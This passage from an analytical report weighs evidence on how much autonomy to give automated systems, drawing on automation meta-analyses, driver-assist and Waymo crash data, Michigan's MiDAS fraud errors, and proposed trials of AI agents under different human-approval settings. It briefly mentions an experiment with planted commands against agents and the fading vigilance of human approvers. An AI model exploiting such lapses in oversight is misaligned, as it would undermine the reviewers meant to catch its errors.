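| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |

People with more automation tended to do better while it worked and worse after it stopped than people with less. The second finding is weaker, since only five of the nine experiments pointed that way. It also concerns a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. At the online shop, this would resemble an outage of the refund agent, when staff who hadn't judged a small refund for months would have to take over. The finding is less informative about an agent that keeps running but sends the wrong amount.

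The trade-off looked strongest when the computer went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that made this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing actions if they might have to take over. The shop could do this by having staff decide a few small refunds by hand each week. The −0.90 is fragile, though, because only two of these six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

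The correlations also don't show how large the effects were. Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment. An organisation needs the sizes to decide whether more automation is worthwhile. Suppose letting the agent pay refunds unreviewed saves the shop £1 on each request it handles correctly and adds £200 to the cost of each failure. The change saves money only if the agent fails on fewer than one request in 201. The experiments can't provide the agent's failure rate, because the researchers chose when the automation would fail.

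### A dispute about control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three tested experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with failures or reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

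Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The software that supported the crew kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings mattered, and crews could know that without knowing what the readings currently were.
- Crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, as the theory predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
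- With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real effect.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection matters most for delegated decisions. Software that helps a crew follow a procedure may well help them manage a broken valve too. But an organisation with an AI agent also needs to know what its staff do when the agent is wrong, which this experiment did not test. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still concluded that designers lack evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. The criticism does not undermine their narrower point that results from students doing simple tasks may not apply to trained crews. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

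Another study in a realistic setting also had encouraging results for high automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Consistent performance isn't necessarily good, but it would be useful to a manager planning staffing.

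A more recent experiment suggests that the reliability of the information people use to check automation matters as much as the degree of automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used an air traffic control simulation in which participants had a simple aid, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more advanced one. Correct highlighting could help them notice when the advanced aid failed. If the highlighting failed too, having both aids could make detection worse, because participants relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. The shop's reviewers face the second situation when the agent writes both the proposed refund and the summary they use to check it.

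In the simpler experiments, the degree of automation predicted how well people coped with a breakdown, but it did not predict this for the nuclear crews. None of these experiments could show whether highly automated systems fail more often.

### Cars that a driver must supervise

Road traffic data record real injuries and the distances driven. In cars at level 2 of the SAE automation scale, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

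In insurance data for BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017, cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction. But the claims data do not record whether drivers had switched partial automation on, which could hide a benefit. If drivers used it for a fifth of their driving and it prevented a quarter of crashes during that time, total claims would fall by only 5%.

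*Convenience or safety system?* (2024) examined police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile for the BMWs and for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. It counted only crashes on limited-access roads, such as motorways, where manufacturers intend drivers to use partial automation. According to the car-buying guide Edmunds, Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without them, and Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. The Rogues with cruise control therefore had only about 10% fewer rear-end crashes than those with just the emergency systems (0.46 / 0.51 ≈ 0.90).

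Edmunds adds that cars with partial automation had even larger reductions, but it is hard to tell why. People who buy the most expensive package may drive more carefully, or on different roads. The researchers also looked at crashes on slow roads, for which the systems are not designed. If cars with the package crash less there too, the automation is unlikely to be the reason.

Among the cars studied, the move to level 2 automation was associated with fewer police-reported crashes, but it is unclear whether it caused the reduction. The newest car in the data is from 2019, so current systems could do better or worse.

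### Driverless taxis

At level 4, a car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions. The best evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an outside analysis of Waymo's crashes. EVwire, a trade publication, reports Waymo's own analysis, which covers more than four times the distance.

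| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To March 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | More than 220 million |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same places, over about 222 billion miles | Estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same cities |
| All crashes that people would typically report to the police | 68% fewer | Not given |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
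| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | Not given | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Not given | 94% fewer |

The two analyses agree closely on injuries, though they are not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. IIHS's broader 68% figure also depends on researchers' judgement about which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless crashes. If they had counted twice as many, the reduction would still have been 36%.

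The most impressive figure, the reduction in serious crashes, is based on the fewest events. Waymo calculates that it had 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Counts for a single city can be too small to support a conclusion. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance in Atlanta, while Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as safe as that driver would have about a 30% chance of having none.

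The reductions extend to several kinds of crash. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. An earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that crashes at intersections fell by 96% and those involving pedestrians by 92%. These results make it unlikely that Waymo avoids only minor collisions.

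Human drivers can be drunk or drowsy, as IIHS's president points out, so their average includes some very dangerous driving and is a fairly low standard in that respect. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver would need a different comparison.

### Why a higher level can be safer

Going from level 2 to level 4 changes more than the amount of supervision. A level 2 car goes wherever its owner drives it, while Waymo chooses its cities and runs its own fleet of cars with expensive sensors. A company also has good reason to remove the driver only where it believes the system can drive safely without one, so the level partly reflects how well the system already performed.

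Supervision can create risks. IIHS warns that watching a level 2 system is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The shop's refund reviewers have a similar job, since they see long runs of correct proposals. A level 4 car does not depend on anyone staying alert.

Waymo's results by city show how much the surroundings matter. Compared with human drivers, it had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, though over relatively few miles. Relative to local drivers, its crash rate was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix (0.65 / 0.24). All these cars were at level 4, so an assessor who knew only the autonomy level would miss that difference.

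An insurer might let an AI system pay windscreen claims without human approval after testing it on thousands of past claims, and have the payment system reject anything unusual. The same insurer might also give staff a general assistant that drafts decisions on every kind of claim. The windscreen system has more autonomy, but it could easily do less harm.

The ideal road test would compare the same car on the same roads with and without a supervising driver. Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes during supervised driving and 64 without a driver. However, it voluntarily discloses mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate for supervised driving.

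### Why crash reports cannot rank the levels

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports are hard to compare by level of automation because companies do not have to report how many miles they drove or whether a person was supervising. IIHS attributed 89 police-reportable crashes to Waymo and ten to Zoox, another driverless car company, but without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell from those counts which is safer.

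The reports also include events that few human drivers would mention. Until a change in 2025, companies had to report a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS removed duplicates, cases in which the automation was off and other irrelevant entries, which left 736 crashes. It judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Comparing the raw totals with police records would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

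A comparison with level 2 also requires knowing how far private owners drive with the system switched on. A taxi operator can inspect its cars after every trip, but a manufacturer may never hear about a dent in a car it sold.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a level 4 service can be safer than human driving. It does not establish that level 4 is safe in general, because IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company.

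### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and set their penalties. It decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

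| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

This comparison is rare because one agency handled both groups during the same 22 months. An early review found a higher error rate for the computer, 93% (Associated Press, 2017), but it covered only 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017), so the 85% from the larger review is the better estimate.

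Involving staff may have prevented far more than half of the errors, or none. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations in both groups were false before anyone reviewed them. For the share to fall to 44%, investigators who kept all 15 sound accusations would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 false ones, a catch rate of 86%, leaving 12 false accusations among 27. But if the investigators received stronger cases to begin with, they may have dropped none. The agency's figures include only people it penalised, so they don't show how many accusations investigators dropped.

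The agency treated the groups differently. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), it said that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Asking the claimant for an explanation might correct a mistake even if the employee's judgement adds nothing. An organisation could require its software to send the same request and wait for a reply.

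The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. In May 2017, the agency counted more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and about 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August, the first group had grown to 40,195 and the second had shrunk to 22,589. The agency did not explain the change. If it moved doubtful cases between the groups, both reversal rates would have changed.

A 44% reversal rate is very high, even for cases that involved an investigator. The agency explained part of it in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), after reviewing 14,454 of these cases. It had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals arose because employers reported wages for a whole quarter and the agency averaged them across the weeks. Someone who earned money in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear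 to have hidden wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

An investigator who accepted the averaging rule would confirm the computer's mistake, however carefully they read the file. Human review protects people from a bad rule only if the reviewer can question the rule. A test that planted only typing errors would not reveal this weakness, so an assessor should also plant cases in which the official rule gives an unjust answer.

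A reversal does not always prove that the original finding was wrong when the agency made it. Some claimants supplied new information. Where averaging was the problem, the agency reversed the finding unless an employer could provide weekly figures, so it may have cleared a few people who had cheated. In most reversals in the full review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered a great deal to them because a fraud finding brought a penalty.

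The reversal rate is also a poor guide to how much each person lost. In the interim review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases, an average of about $800 each, partly because it had often collected nothing. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million across all the reviews. About 3,000 people, some of whom had suffered severe financial damage, then shared a $20 million settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

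In Michigan, an assessor who ranked the two groups of findings by level of automation would have correctly identified the less reliable one. But the supervised findings were also unreliable, so rating them as low risk because an investigator was involved would have been badly wrong.

### Trials of AI agents at different settings

The most useful evidence for an organisation would come from running one AI agent on the same tasks under different approval rules. There appears to be no sound public trial of this kind from 2025 or 2026, at least none that reports harm, errors and completed work together. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured how often testers refused, but every tester had the same approval screen. Records of ordinary use don't allow a fair comparison either, because developers choose their own settings and may approve each step only when the work is delicate.

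Anyone running a trial needs to count completed work, because an agent that finishes nothing does no damage. The table gives invented results for 1,000 identical tasks at each setting.

| | A person approves each action | A person can veto | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 700 | 900 | 950 |
| Completed tasks that caused harm | 14 | 18 | 38 |
| Harm per 100 completed tasks | 2 | 2 | 4 |

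In this example, a veto would be slightly better than approving each action, and it would save a lot of work. Approving each action leads to only 14 harmful results, but it leaves 300 tasks for staff. If they do those by hand and cause harm in 3% of them, the total rises to 23. With a veto, staff have only 100 tasks left and the total is 21. Letting the agent act alone leads to about 40 harmful results.

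A real trial would have to be larger, with about 1,500 completed tasks at each setting to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 2% and 4%, assuming that failures were independent. The researchers would assign tasks to settings at random and run the agent in a copy of the organisation's systems, so that an error such as deleting a database would do no real damage. Each reviewer should also handle well over 50 requests, because a shorter trial would miss the decline in refusals that Anthropic found and overstate how well approval works in daily use.
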